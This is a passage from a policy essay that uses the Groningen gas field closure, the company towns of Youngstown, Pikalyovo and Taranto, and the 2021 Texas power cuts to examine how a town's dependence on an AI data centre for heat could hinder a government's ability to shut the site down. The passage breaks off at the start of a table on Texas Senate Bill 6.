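The new economics minister, Erik Wiebes, accepted the advice within hours. DutchNews.nl's *Minister will slash Dutch natural gas production, but at what cost?* (2018) quotes him calling the cut "an enormous social challenge". Weeks later the cabinet decided to end extraction by 2030. After another quake in 2019, it brought the date forward to 2022 but kept the field in reserve for extreme cold. Regular production continued until 1 October 2023, and a law passed in April 2024 made the closure permanent.

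### What made it possible to stop

Closing the field required more nitrogen, and the government could have had it sooner. Gasunie Transport Services began considering another nitrogen plant in 2014 and pressed for a decision in 2016. The oil companies lobbied against the plant, fearing that it would leave some of their gas in the ground permanently. The finance ministry objected to the cost of €500 million and left the decision to the next cabinet. That was about twelve days of the state's gas income in 2013, or two months of it in 2017. The next cabinet approved the plant, which came into service around the end of 2022, less than a year before the field stopped producing gas.

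Demand for Groningen gas also fell as large users in the Netherlands switched to other gas and neighbouring countries adapted their networks. Harry van der Meijden, a former head of the regulator, told the inquiry he had been annoyed to find that supply was much more flexible than the ministry had led him to expect. Gas supply continued each time the minister adopted the regulator's advice.

Closing the field had also become politically easier. The state's income from all Dutch gas fell from €15.3 billion in 2013 to €3.2 billion in 2017, while the economy recovered, so closure would hurt the budget less.

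Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, prices soared, and other countries wanted Groningen to produce more. The Dutch government had rarely had a stronger financial reason to increase production. It still capped that year's output at 2.8 billion cubic metres and kept to its plan to stop production in 2023, according to Today in the Markets' *Dutch gasfield that caused earthquakes earned oil majors billions* (2023). This is good evidence that neither dependence nor revenue always prevents a shutdown, at least once a replacement is nearly ready and a government has publicly committed itself.

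### Heating, revenue and safety

Two official investigations examined how the government had weighed these interests. The Dutch Safety Board, an independent body that investigates accidents and disasters, published the first in February 2015. It found no sign that earthquake safety had influenced decisions on extraction, according to Space Daily's *Dutch put production before safety in quake hit area* (2015). The board described the companies and the ministry as a closed system. DutchNews.nl's *Public safety downplayed for profits in Groningen gas fields* (2015) reports that it also criticised the regulator for lacking independence.

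The parliamentary inquiry, which reported in February 2023, went further, concluding that money had dominated the decisions and calling security of supply a "smokescreen". The ministry had warned that old people might freeze and hospitals might run into trouble, but in an acute shortage the government could have cut off large factories first. The government had not yet settled who would have the authority to do that. The inquiry found no evidence that the ministry had actively looked for ways to manage with less gas before 2018.

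"Smokescreen" describes 2013 to 2017 well, but it understates the real dependence on the gas. Several former heads of the regulator told the inquiry that they would have stopped production at a smaller field immediately after quakes this strong, but that Groningen was too important to supply. A smaller field would also have earned less, so this comparison cannot fully separate the need for heat from the need for revenue. The production figures are better evidence, because the need for heat could justify only 27 to 40 billion cubic metres in 2013. Revenue and sales targets more likely explain the rest, as well as the refusal to build a nitrogen plant that would have lowered the minimum needed for heating. After 2018, when the government was trying to stop production, the remaining delay had more to do with supply.

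The dispute lasted so long partly because hardly anyone could check the ministry's claim. Only GasTerra and Gasunie Transport Services could estimate how much Groningen gas the country needed. The regulator could not, and Van der Meijden preferred not to know in case the figure swayed his judgement about safety. A town heated by an AI site could face the same problem if only the operator and the heating company know how much heat the reserve boilers can supply in January. An independent test of those boilers would be cheap and would stop either company from exaggerating how badly the town needs the servers.

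### One province and the whole country

The whole country shared the benefits of the gas, while the damage fell on one thinly populated province and its neighbours. By the end of 2022, people had filed more than 267,000 damage claims. More than 27,000 buildings needed reinforcing so that occupants would have time to escape before the building collapsed, and builders had finished only about 30% of them. Many residents spent years waiting for inspectors and could not sell their houses. Damage may continue even after extraction stops, since quakes may go on for decades. The planned closure also delayed some of the reinforcement, because Wiebes expected it to reduce the number of houses needing the work to 3,000 and slowed the programme. By mid-2019, 26,000 houses were waiting for an inspection.

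Most people in the Netherlands gained from Groningen's gas and had little reason to give it up. An AI site that heats a town would reverse this pattern, because most of the country would lose no heating if the site closed.

*The Dutch are filling gas wells with cement* (Garicano, 2026) argues that a small group who were losing a lot from the gas field defeated a large majority who each gained a little. Garicano values the remaining gas at around €200 billion, enough to pay every resident of the province €150,000 and leave €110 billion over. This estimate uses 2026 prices and excludes the costs of extraction and further damage. Even at the 2013 rate, the gas would take nine years to extract. Still, if Groningers could close a field that valuable, a town heated by a data centre might be able to keep it open. But the Groningers needed more than five years of protests and lawsuits after the Huizinge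 earthquake, while a town fighting an overnight shutdown order would have to persuade a judge to suspend it within days.

### Pressure to reopen the field

The argument over the field continued after the closure law. An estimated 450 to 550 billion cubic metres of gas remain underground, and supplies became tight again in 2026. In June, Dutch gas storage was only 19% full, compared with 50% a year earlier (Darroch, *Gasunie warns winter gas reserves need to be refilled faster*, 2026). A cold January had drained stocks, and traders were putting off purchases because prices had jumped by about half. In July, Qatar's state gas company extended its restrictions on deliveries to Europe because of the conflict between the United States and Iran (Darroch, *Middle East conflict adds to pressure to fill Dutch gas reserves*). By October, the government had lowered its storage target to 64%, and the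 Netherlands was heading into winter with historically low stocks (GIC, *Newsnight*, 2026).

The cabinet had already refused in March to keep the field available, according to the partisan blog GeenStijl. By August a contractor had sealed about 70 of the 300 wells with cement. Garicano says the government's Mining Council had advised mothballing them instead. He objects that sealing idle wells makes nobody safer and only prevents a later government from changing its mind. Residents have reason to want the closure to be irreversible, because they had heard many promises and any cold winter could tempt a government to reopen usable wells.

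In October the right-wing party JA21 proposed a law to keep wells and equipment ready as an emergency reserve, which would mean extracting a little gas to keep them working. OOG Groningen's *Overheden Groningen en Noord-Drenthe willen dat JA21 wetsvoorstel over gaswinning intrekt* (2026) reports that governments in the region asked the party to withdraw the proposal, because the promise of permanent closure was the basis for safety and rebuilding trust. On 3 December several parties in parliament complained that the country's emergency gas stock would last only two weeks, according to Nieuws.nl's *Gasnoodvoorraad te klein volgens Kamer* (2026).

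A few winters after closing an AI site, an official could face similar demands to reopen it if the town's replacement heat is expensive or unreliable. Unless the owner had removed the servers, restarting them would also be much easier than drilling out 500 metres of cement.

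## Company towns: Pikalyovo, Taranto and Youngstown

In a company town, one employer provides most of the jobs and often the housing, heat or other services. Unlike in Groningen, the people who benefit most from the plant are also harmed by it, because they breathe its smoke. They have strong reasons to defend the plant, but they may have no say over what its owner does.

Plant closures in three company towns ended differently. In Youngstown, Ohio, a company shut a steel mill in 1977, and a broad local campaign failed to reopen it. In the Russian town of Pikalyovo, the prime minister ordered idle factories to restart in 2009, two days after residents blocked a highway. In Taranto, Italy, a judge ordered the dirtiest part of a steelworks to stop in 2012, but successive governments kept it open until the courts prevailed in November 2026. Taranto was the only one of the three towns where anyone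 wanted the plant closed because it was dangerous.

### What losing a large employer does

Most people who lose their jobs in a closure find work again, but often at lower pay. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used Pennsylvania's wage records to follow people who had spent at least six years with one employer and then left during a mass layoff in the 1980s. They compared these people with similar workers who kept their jobs. Five years or more after the layoff, the displaced workers were earning about 25% less than they would have otherwise.

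Some laid-off workers also die earlier. Sullivan and Till von Wachter matched Pennsylvania employment records to death records in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009). Among men with long service, death rates were 50 to 100% higher than expected in the year after a layoff, and still 10 to 15% higher twenty years later. They calculated that a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. Employers may lay off their least healthy workers first, which would exaggerate the effect, but this bias is smaller when a firm lays off much of its workforce at once.

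The town also loses tax revenue. Leo Feler and Mine Senses, in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods* (2017), studied parts of the United States where competition from Chinese imports had hurt local industry. House prices and business activity fell, which reduced revenue from the property and sales taxes that pay for local services, and state and federal money made up only part of the loss. These industries declined slowly, so a sudden closure might do more damage to a town's budget.

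A mayor who defends a dangerous plant may therefore be trying to protect people's health as well as their pay. A closure also hurts less if other employers nearby are hiring.

### Youngstown

On 19 September 1977, the Youngstown Sheet and Tube Company announced that it would close most of its Campbell Works. Estimates of the jobs lost range from 4,100 (Geewax, *About 10,000 steel jobs were lost in less than three years*) to about 5,000 (*The New York Review of Books*). The difference may depend partly on whether office staff are counted.

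In *The Local Labor-Market Response to a Plant Shutdown* (1980), Bagshaw and Schnorbus, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimated how the mill's closure affected employment around Youngstown. They used the relationship between local and national employment from 1971 to August 1977 to predict local employment for the next twenty months had the mill stayed open, then compared the prediction with the actual figures. Employment fell by about 4,600 at the end of 1977, with a 95% range of roughly 1,900 to 7,400. It then resumed its usual path and passed its earlier peak within a year.

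A survey of 282 steelworkers, taken about six months after the mill closed, suggested that around a third had found work, though not always permanent or comparable work. Another third had retired early or moved away, and the rest were still looking. By autumn 1979 only about 600 of the former steelworkers remained unemployed. Many of those with new jobs had gone to a nearby General Motors factory, which was expanding because small cars were selling well. Bagshaw and Schnorbus also found that much of the harm fell on people who had never worked at the mill, because the steelworkers took jobs that people who were already unemployed might otherwise have got.

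These results describe one closure in a growing economy. The mill provided only about 2% of the area's jobs, so the region depended much more on steel than on this plant. The other mills soon closed too. The Vindicator's *Youngstown still reeling from effects of Black Monday* quotes the labour lawyer Staughton Lynd's count of 1,500 jobs lost at the Brier Hill Works and 3,500 at US Steel's local mills, which brought the total for the three closures to about 10,000. According to Guerrieri, the valley lost 50,000 jobs within five years of the first closure. The city's population has fallen from more than 150,000 in the mid-twentieth century to less than 65,000. The Cleveland study used data only up to April 1979, so it could not have captured this collapse.

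Within weeks of the announcement, local churches formed the Ecumenical Coalition of the Mahoning Valley. It proposed that workers and residents buy the Campbell Works, modernise it and run it themselves. Macmillan's *Sources for America's History* reprints a description of the alliance as an unusual mixture of church groups, left-wing activists and steelworkers. Residents pledged savings, but the plan also needed about $245 million in federal loan guarantees. Commonweal reported that the Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration rejected the request.

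The federal officials had financial reasons to refuse. The guarantee was far larger than the agency normally gave a single project. The mill was old, and the Lykes Corporation, a New Orleans conglomerate that had bought Sheet and Tube in 1969, had invested little in it. The new owners would have had to borrow heavily to re-equip it, in an industry that was already closing plants.

Federal officials were more helpful to the company. Lykes wanted to merge with LTV, another conglomerate with a steel business, and the US attorney general approved the merger against the advice of his antitrust staff. The merged company then announced that it would close Brier Hill.

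McCoy's *Resisting Rust* dates the campaigners' direct action from 1977 to 1983 and says they hoped to buy US Steel's local works as well as the Campbell Works. But they had no way to stop an owner from closing its mill. American law did not even require advance notice of a large closure until 1988. The closure also did not cut off anyone's heat or water, so federal officials could refuse the campaigners without causing an emergency.

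### Pikalyovo

In Pikalyovo, a town of 22,000 people east of St Petersburg, the main employer controlled an essential service. Most jobs were in three factories that had been a single complex in Soviet times. The largest, BaselCement, belonged to the billionaire Oleg Deripaska and made alumina, the raw material for aluminium. A cement works and a chemical plant, each with a different owner, relied on its by-products.

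BaselCement stopped production in January 2009 because its supplies had become too expensive, leaving 2,500 people without work, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Takes Control in Angry Town*. The other two factories then ran short of materials and idled another 1,300 workers. Carnegie Endowment's *Pikalyovo 2009* (2009) adds that the financial crisis had sharply cut the prices of aluminium and cement, so the factories had been losing money.

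BaselCement also owned the power station that supplied the town's heat and hot water. Workers whom BaselCement had stopped paying stopped paying their utility bills. The Moscow Times' *Pikalyovo Wants Putin to Throw Pen Again* reports that the town administration came to owe the company about 125 million rubles ($4 million) for heat. According to The Independent, there was no longer enough money to run the power station, the town's gas supply stopped, and homes, kindergartens and hospitals lost their hot water.

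The weather was getting warmer, so nobody was likely to freeze. But with the hot water off, one family was heating a pot of water on the stove when it tipped over, and a two-year-old boy in the family died of burns.

Pikalyovo residents had already picketed government offices when several hundred of them blocked the main highway for hours on 2 June. The blockade caused a 400 km traffic jam, according to The Moscow Times' *Protests Spur Plan to Seize Factories*. They left after the regional governor sent 5 million rubles towards unpaid wages and hot water. The next day a ruling-party member of parliament proposed nationalising the factories for 1.5 billion rubles ($50 million).

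Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, flew in on 4 June. In front of television cameras, he compared the owners to cockroaches, threw a pen at Deripaska and told him to sign a supply agreement. The terms included cheaper raw materials and lower rail charges. Workers received more than 40 million rubles in pay, or roughly 10,000 rubles ($325) each. The government also pressed state-controlled Gazprom to charge the factories less for energy, according to the Taipei Times (2016).

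Pikalyovo's factories had been idle for months before residents blocked the road. They got money from the governor the same day and a visit from the prime minister within two days. The blockade held up thousands of drivers who had nothing to do with Pikalyovo, and it embarrassed the national government. Youngstown's campaign had wider support and a much more detailed plan, but nothing it did forced Washington to respond.

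Deripaska lost face, but his factory gained cheaper supplies and transport. He need not have planned this. When a plant's closure hurts a town, the government may find it quickest to give the owner whatever will get the plant running.

The rescue did not solve the factories' commercial problems. The Carnegie Endowment noted that nobody was buying cement. Seven years later, regional officials were still presenting a plan to diversify the town's economy by 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Most Infamous Company Town Gets a Roadmap to Economic Success* (2016).

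The Pikalyovo protest also changed how officials behaved elsewhere, making it harder to shut off a factory in another town. Observers quoted in The Moscow Times' *Putin's Cure for Pikalyovo May Turn to Poison* warned that paying the workers set a risky precedent. A week after Putin's visit, President Dmitry Medvedev threatened to dismiss governors who failed to deal with unemployment and unpaid wages. The Moscow Times' *Urals Region Prevents a Repeat of Pikalyovo* describes how a gas company then tried to cut off a porcelain factory that owed it 40 million rubles. The governor stepped in before anyone had blocked a road.

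Putin treated the hot water and the factories as one problem, but the town could have had hot water without running the factories. The heating debt was $4 million, about $180 per resident. The government could have paid for the power station's gas and decided about the factories later. If the factories had been dangerous, restarting them to restore hot water would have been a serious mistake.

### Taranto: the judge and the decree

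In 2012 the Ilva steelworks in Taranto, a port of about 200,000 people, employed roughly 12,000 workers and made close to a third of Italy's steel. Its coke ovens and blast furnaces, known as the hot area, stand next to a residential district.

Epidemiologists working for the court attributed 386 deaths over thirteen years to industrial emissions, or about 30 a year. A national study of polluted sites found that death rates in Taranto were 14% above the regional average for men and 8% above it for women. The city also has a refinery and a naval dockyard, so the steelworks may not account for all of the excess. But the judge, Patrizia Todisco, thought the evidence was strong enough, and in July 2012 she ordered that the hot area be seized and production there stopped.

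The government responded in December with a decree that parliament soon made law. It created a legal category for factories of national strategic interest, open to any plant with at least 200 workers. When absolutely necessary to protect jobs and production, the environment minister could authorise such a factory to keep operating for up to 36 months while it made the improvements required by a revised environmental permit. The minister could do this even if a court had seized the plant. The decree named Ilva's Taranto works as one of these factories.

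In less than five months, the government had moved the decision from a court, which had to consider the evidence of a crime, to a minister, who could also consider jobs and steel. It had not shown that the judge was wrong about the danger.

Judges in Taranto asked the Constitutional Court to strike the law down. In 2013 it refused, holding that no constitutional right, including the right to health, could become a "tyrant" over the others. Parliament could balance health against employment, provided the permit set real conditions and somebody enforced them. But in 2018 the court struck down a decree that had let a blast furnace keep running after an accident there killed a worker, because the decree required no immediate safety measures.

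A rough calculation suggests why the 2013 court might have seen a real conflict. If each of the 30 deaths a year came ten years early, pollution was taking 300 years of life annually. If closure put 8,600 people out of work and shortened each of their lives by one year, the lower end of the Pennsylvania estimate, it would take 8,600 years of life. Cleaner air would need almost 29 years to save as many.

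This calculation probably overstates the harm of closure. The Pennsylvania figure applies to men with long service who got little help after losing their jobs, whereas Italy pays laid-off workers part of their wages, sometimes for years. The calculation also ignores nonfatal illness and assumes the government could help the workers only by keeping the furnaces burning.

### Taranto: how the closure finally happened

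The 2013 ruling rested partly on a time limit, but later governments kept postponing the improvements, eventually to August 2023. Residents sued in Milan, and the court there asked the EU Court of Justice whether European law allowed the delays. In June 2024 the EU court ruled that a permit must take account of effects on health, and that if a plant causes serious and significant dangers, the authorities may not keep extending the deadline and must suspend operation. It left the Milan judges to decide whether Taranto was such a plant.

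On 27 July 2026 Milan's appeal court gave the operator of the former Ilva steelworks in Taranto 90 days to close the plant's hot area. The judges partly upheld the residents' complaint, overturned the first verdict and pointed to the plant's continuing deterioration, according to Domani's *Ex Ilva, la Corte d'appello di Milano*. Mantovani (2026), in *Ex Ilva, la Corte d'appello di Milano ordina lo stop*, cites a finding that people living nearby still faced a high risk of serious harm. In September the court refused to suspend its order, according to Il Post's *L'ex ILVA di Taranto dovrà chiudere entro la fine di ottobre* (2026).

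In October the government issued another, much weaker decree. It let the state-appointed managers keep the plant warm until Italy's highest appeal court ruled, and no later than 15 December, according to Pace's *Ex Ilva, la Cassazione conferma lo stop all'area a caldo* (2026). Quero's *Ex Ilva, governo* (2026) reports that the decree also extended wage support to June 2027. On 29 October the court rejected every appeal. It held that the right to work cannot be set against health, according to Teleborsa's *Ex Ilva, Cassazione conferma stop* (2026), whereas the Constitutional Court had allowed the two to be balanced in 2013.

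The operator began switching off the plant within days. On 6 November its director told the unions that nothing had been burning since that morning, according to Sky TG24's *Ex Ilva, tutti gli impianti dell'area a caldo sono stati spenti* (2026). The shutdown came 102 days after the Milan order and more than fourteen years after Todisco's. If the old rate of 30 deaths a year had continued, the delay would have caused more than 400 deaths. The true number is probably lower, because production fell sharply over that period.

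The fall in production also makes it harder to credit the courts alone. By 2026 only one of the four remaining blast furnaces was in use, and the company was surviving on government loans, according to Il Post's *L'ex ILVA deve chiudere davvero* (2026). Adolfo Urso, the industry minister, said Italy's steel output had risen in both 2025 and 2026 despite Ilva's troubles, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ex Ilva*. Italy needed Taranto's steel less than it had in 2012. The Dutch government also found it easier to close the Groningen field once the income from it had shrunk.

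Workers still depended on the plant. The company asked for wage support for about 8,600 people, and the group's steelworks in northern Italy had lost their supplier. Employees there went on strike repeatedly in the weeks before the final ruling. The government promised the Genoa plant 35,000 tonnes of steel coil a month from January, presumably from other producers, enough to use much of its capacity.

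Taranto had no comparable replacement ready. In July il Giornale's *Ex Ilva, parte il piano salva-esuberi. Per 4 anni forni elettrici impossibili* (2026) reported that cleaner electric furnaces would be impossible there for four years. The Siberian reactors had stayed open until the new boilers worked, but the Taranto furnaces closed before new jobs were available. Payments to workers could temporarily substitute for those jobs. At an illustrative €20,000 each, supporting 8,600 workers would cost €172 million a year, which is expensive but affordable for a country of Italy's size. The unions wanted pay guarantees and a plan for restarting work, and their meeting with the labour ministry on 6 November ended without agreement.

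### Why the three cases ended differently

| | Youngstown | Pikalyovo | Taranto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted closure | The owner | The owners | Judges and some residents |
| Reason | Losses | Losses | Pollution |
| Workers affected | About 4,200 | About 3,800 | About 8,600 in 2026 |
| Essential service lost | None | Hot water | None |
| National government's response | Refused to fund a reopening | Made the owners restart | Overrode the first court order |

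The number of jobs does not explain these outcomes. Youngstown lost slightly more jobs than Pikalyovo and got much less help, though its mill employed a far smaller share of the local workforce. In all three cases the national government had more influence than the town over whether production continued, and it often acted for national reasons. Russia's leaders feared unrest in other industrial towns, and Italy's wanted to keep a large part of the country's steel industry. American officials considered the Youngstown mill a poor investment.

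Who wanted the closure also mattered. An owner who is losing money can usually just close the plant, but residents and judges who want to close a profitable or strategically important one have to overcome its owner, and perhaps the government as well. An AI site that officials consider dangerous would resemble Taranto in this respect, unless its owner agreed that it was dangerous.

Residents may also want different things. Youngstown's campaigners could speak for most of the valley because nearly everyone wanted the mill back. In Taranto some residents were suing to close the hot area while others earned their living there, and some families must have had reasons to want it both closed and kept open. Ministers could cite the workers' interests to justify keeping the plant open, but the residents who sued could get a court to hear them without majority support in the town.

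We can't use three closures, chosen for their different outcomes, to estimate how often dependence protects a plant. They also leave out plants that nobody tried to close. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, where several companies had plants, adopted air pollution controls in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had founded and still dominated, did not adopt them until 1962. Crenson found that the company had done little open lobbying, and argued that its reputation for power was enough to keep the subject off the agenda. Critics replied that it is very hard to prove why something did not happen, and Gary may have had other reasons to wait.

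### What carries over to data centres

A large data centre may employ one or two hundred permanent staff, and the much larger construction crews leave when the building is finished. If each permanent employee earned $100,000, a government could pay 150 of them for a year for $15 million. The threat of job losses, which helped keep Taranto's furnaces burning and worried officials at the Siberian reactors, should therefore be a small obstacle to closing an AI site. Closing the site might also hurt businesses that rely on its models, as the northern steelworks relied on Taranto, but those businesses could be anywhere in the world.

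The comparison with AI sites is much stronger for heat. If a shutdown order spared an AI company's heat pumps and boilers but ended its computing income, the company could still leave a town in Pikalyovo's position unless somebody else had the money and the legal right to run them. The tax revenue discussed earlier would also matter more to a council than the few jobs.

A legislature could also copy Italy's legal device. The original law required a site to have at least 200 workers, which would have excluded most data centres, but a legislature could set a lower threshold. Governments already regard some computing as strategic. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, mainly to help them through cyberattacks and other emergencies. That status does not exempt a site from court orders, but Italy took only a few months to give a steelworks such an exemption.

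Servers are easier to shut down temporarily than blast furnaces. Il Post explains that the managers kept Taranto's last furnace warm because letting it go cold would permanently damage it. Even a temporary closure could therefore have destroyed what the appeal was about, which gave the government an argument for waiting. Operators can switch most servers off and on again with little damage, so a court could stop an AI site for two weeks while it examined the evidence. If there turned out to be no danger, the owner would have lost two weeks of income.

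A town may also be as weak against an AI company as company towns have been against their employers. Youngstown could not keep a mill whose owner wanted to leave, and an AI company can move its computing elsewhere much more easily than a steelmaker can move a furnace. The threat of leaving might be enough to discourage a council from asking for inspections or supporting a regulator's order, especially if the site pays for the schools, so the council could end up protecting the site even if nobody in the town much liked it.

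## Power cuts in Texas and the customers who are exempt

Electricity companies decide in advance which customers to exempt from power cuts, whereas the Italian government exempted the Taranto steelworks from a court order after the judge had issued it. When a grid runs short of power, its operators disconnect some customers so that the rest still have power. They keep lists of critical sites that should stay connected, such as hospitals and police stations.

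In February 2021, Texas's lists of customers exempt from power cuts left out most of the gas wells and processing plants that supplied the state's power stations. During a severe freeze that month, operators cut power to some of these sites, which reduced the gas supply and made the power shortage worse. Texas has since moved to protect critical gas sites. In 2025 it also passed a law requiring most new large users of electricity, including data centres, to be ready for disconnection in an emergency. An AI site that heated a town would be an obvious target of the 2025 law, even though it would have a claim to protection under the earlier policy.

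### Four kinds of link

Gas wells need electricity and many power stations need gas. Engineers call this two-way dependence interdependency. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) sorted such links into four kinds in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, and an AI site could have all four.

A physical link carries energy or materials, such as heat from the servers to a town's radiators. A cyber link carries information, as when the heating company's control software runs on those servers. Two systems have a geographic link if one local event can disable both, such as a flood that reaches the servers and the reserve boilers next door. Any other link is logical, and usually works through money, law or people's decisions. A council that pays for its schools with tax from the site has a logical link to it. A rule that forbids the electricity company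 to disconnect the site creates another logical link, which would remain even if the town had a spare boiler.

Later researchers simulated how failures spread through such links. In *Modeling and simulating critical infrastructures and their interdependencies* (2003), Rinaldi expected models to give considerable insight into how linked systems behave under stress. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), paired each point in one network with a point in another, so that losing either disabled both. Removing a few more points at random could then make both networks collapse suddenly, whereas a single network would shrink gradually.

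This model fits real networks poorly because many sites have batteries or a second supplier, and it leaves out the physics of how electricity flows. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Mert Korkali and colleagues, 2017) compared the model with more realistic simulations of a power grid and its communications. In all but the most extreme case, closer links between the two made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could use the communications to control it. The simple models are a good reason to look for hidden links, but I would not use them to estimate how likely a particular town is to lose its heat.

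### The freeze of February 2021

FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, led the official inquiry. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), attributes the crisis to the cold, which froze power stations and the wells and plants that supplied them with gas. On the worst day, Texas gas production was 70% below its January average.

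Heating was also pushing up demand for electricity. On the evening of 14 February, demand reached 69,871 MW, a winter record for ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid. After midnight, power stations failed faster than ERCOT could make up for the lost power.

A grid has to match generation to demand at every moment. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal 60 cycles a second. If the frequency stays too low for too long, power stations disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which leaves even less generation. That night ERCOT's operators had nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting, which could have blacked out the whole grid. The frequency stayed below the critical level for more than four of those minutes.

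ERCOT ordered the first cut, of 1,000 MW, at 1:20 a.m. By seven that evening it was cutting 20,000 MW, and cuts continued for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the power loss, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

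Some of the cuts hit gas wells and processing plants, whose equipment needs electricity. Gas production fell further, and power stations that might have relieved the shortage lost fuel.

This feedback is the best-known part of the story, but it probably explains only a small part of the shortage. Across Texas and the neighbouring states that the inquiry covered, freezing caused 44% of generator failures and fuel problems caused 31%. Gas supply accounted for most of the fuel problems, or 27% of all failures. Loss of electricity, in turn, caused about 23.5% of the fall in gas production. If generators failed in proportion to the missing gas, the loss of electricity at gas sites accounts for roughly this share of the failures:

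0.27 × 0.235 ≈ 6%

The deliberate cuts caused only some of that, because ice and wind also brought down power lines. FERC and NERC could not separate the two causes. They found that 60% of the gas-fired generating units with fuel supply problems had those problems before the first cut. But the 6% is an average over many failures, so the feedback may have mattered more in particular places at the worst hours.

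The crisis is also evidence of how willing people are to cut off something essential. ERCOT ordered cuts that left millions of homes without power in freezing weather, and FERC and NERC concluded that the operators had acted correctly. The operators could see the danger on an instrument, nobody disputed it, and everyone might have lost power if they had done nothing. They also had a procedure and clear authority to follow it. An official who suspected that an AI system was dangerous might have none of these advantages.

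The political consequences were still serious. By mid-March, ERCOT's board had fired its chief executive, and all three members of the state's Public Utility Commission had resigned or said they would. Critics blamed them mainly for failing to prepare the state for the cold and for how they handled the crisis, so this is weak evidence that officials are punished for ordering a necessary cut. But an official deciding whether to leave a town without heat may still fear losing their job.

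### Why the gas sites were not on the list

ERCOT decides how much power to cut, and local electricity companies choose which circuits to cut. ERCOT had not anticipated that the cuts would reach gas facilities. The local companies had plans to spare critical customers, but most of the gas production and processing sites the inquiry surveyed had never been identified to them as critical.

The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, told the inquiry that the wording of a form may have kept gas producers from applying for protection from power cuts. Gas facilities that supplied power stations could apply, but the form said it was not for "field services", a term that normally includes gas producers. At least one producer had enrolled some of its sites in a programme that pays customers to be switched off in an emergency.

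Pipelines did much better, and the cuts affected very few of their sites. Only 10 of the 32 pipelines that provided data had any facilities on the protected lists, but all 32 had backup generators or batteries at their major facilities.

*System and Sector Interdependencies* reports that an American commission on infrastructure warned in the 1990s that links like these can go unrecognised until a major failure. Texas had less excuse for missing them, because it had already had such a failure during a freeze in 2011. A federal report afterwards named deliberate power cuts as one of three main causes of lost gas production, along with frozen wells and icy roads. Ten years later, protection from power cuts still depended largely on each owner filling in the right form.

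A town heated by servers could make the same mistake. If nobody has told the electricity company where the heat goes, it may know the site only as a large data centre, which looks like an ideal customer to disconnect on a freezing night. Disconnecting the site to keep people warm could then cut off the town's heating.

### What an exemption costs everyone else

FERC and NERC recommended that electricity companies identify critical gas sites and protect them from manual and automatic power cuts. They also wanted grid operators to stop relying on those sites to reduce demand in an emergency. Texas had passed Senate Bill 3 in June 2021, which ordered officials to map the state's electricity supply chain and write rules for designating gas facilities as critical. Only a facility prepared to operate in a weather emergency can qualify, which is sensible because sparing a well that will freeze anyway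 achieves little.

Every exemption leaves fewer customers to share the cuts. Operators try to rotate them, so that each neighbourhood loses power for an hour or so and then gets it back. How long each one spends in the dark depends on a simple ratio:

Share of time without power = power operators must cut ÷ power they are allowed to cut

In 2021 ERCOT had to cut up to 28% of demand. It also had to keep at least 25% in reserve for automatic equipment that disconnects customers if the frequency collapses. Suppose, for illustration, that critical sites used another 30%. Operators could then rotate the cuts among the remaining 45%, and each customer in that group would be without power 62% of the time (28 ÷ 45), or about 15 hours a day. If the critical list grew to 40%, this would rise to 80%, or about 19 hours. At 47%, operators could no longer rotate the cuts because they would have to keep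 every unprotected customer switched off.

During the power cuts in Texas, Austin's electricity company could not restore power to the customers it had cut off, because the only other circuits it could have cut served critical sites such as hospitals and water treatment centres. Sparing a hospital usually means sparing everyone on the same circuit, so some homes kept their power while others nearby went without it for days.

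Exempting large AI sites would use up this room quickly. When Texas cut 20,000 MW in 2021, 4.5 million people lost power, or about 225 people per megawatt. At that ratio, exempting a 500 MW site would leave roughly 110,000 more people without power. This is a rough estimate, because fallen lines caused some of the outages and some of the 20,000 MW was cut from businesses.

### If an AI site joined the list

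A critical-load list governs which customers are cut off when power is short. It would not legally prevent a regulator from closing an AI site for safety reasons, if the regulator had that authority, but it could make closure harder in practice.

The owner would gain an official written statement that disconnecting the site endangers the public, and could use it when asking a judge to suspend a closure order. The electricity company's staff would practise keeping the site on, although a safety regulator might need them to know how to turn it off. Residents on the same circuit would have another reason to defend the site, because they would share its protection from power cuts.

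Texas law would probably not classify an AI site as a critical industrial customer merely because it heats homes. The category covers only customers for whom a power cut would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition on their own premises, so a loss of heat in homes elsewhere would not count. The legislature could widen the definition, however, and might face pressure to do so after a winter in which people had frozen.

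A better rule would protect the heating equipment but still allow the servers to be cut off. In Odense, an electricity company could in principle cut off Meta's servers but keep supplying the heating company's pumps, some of which can draw heat from outside air instead of from the servers. At a site where the pumps and servers share one connection, somebody would have to pay for separate wiring, which is much easier to arrange before construction.

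Backup power at the places that need it would also shorten the list of exempt circuits, because operators would not have to spare a circuit if the people on it could manage for a few days without the grid. The pipelines that kept running on their own generators in the 2021 power cuts suggest that this works. In May 2026, Texas adopted rules for a programme that helps to pay for emergency power at hospitals, nursing homes and water utilities, according to the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *PUC of Texas Adopts Rule for Texas Backup Power Package Program* (2026).

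### Senate Bill 6

Critical-load lists protect some customers from disconnection, but Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed in June 2025, makes others easier to disconnect. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the bill could prevent a repeat of 2021, when homes lost power while nearby industrial users kept running.

The text of the law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, creates three separate ways to reduce what large users take from the grid:

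| Method | Who it covers | When it applies | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
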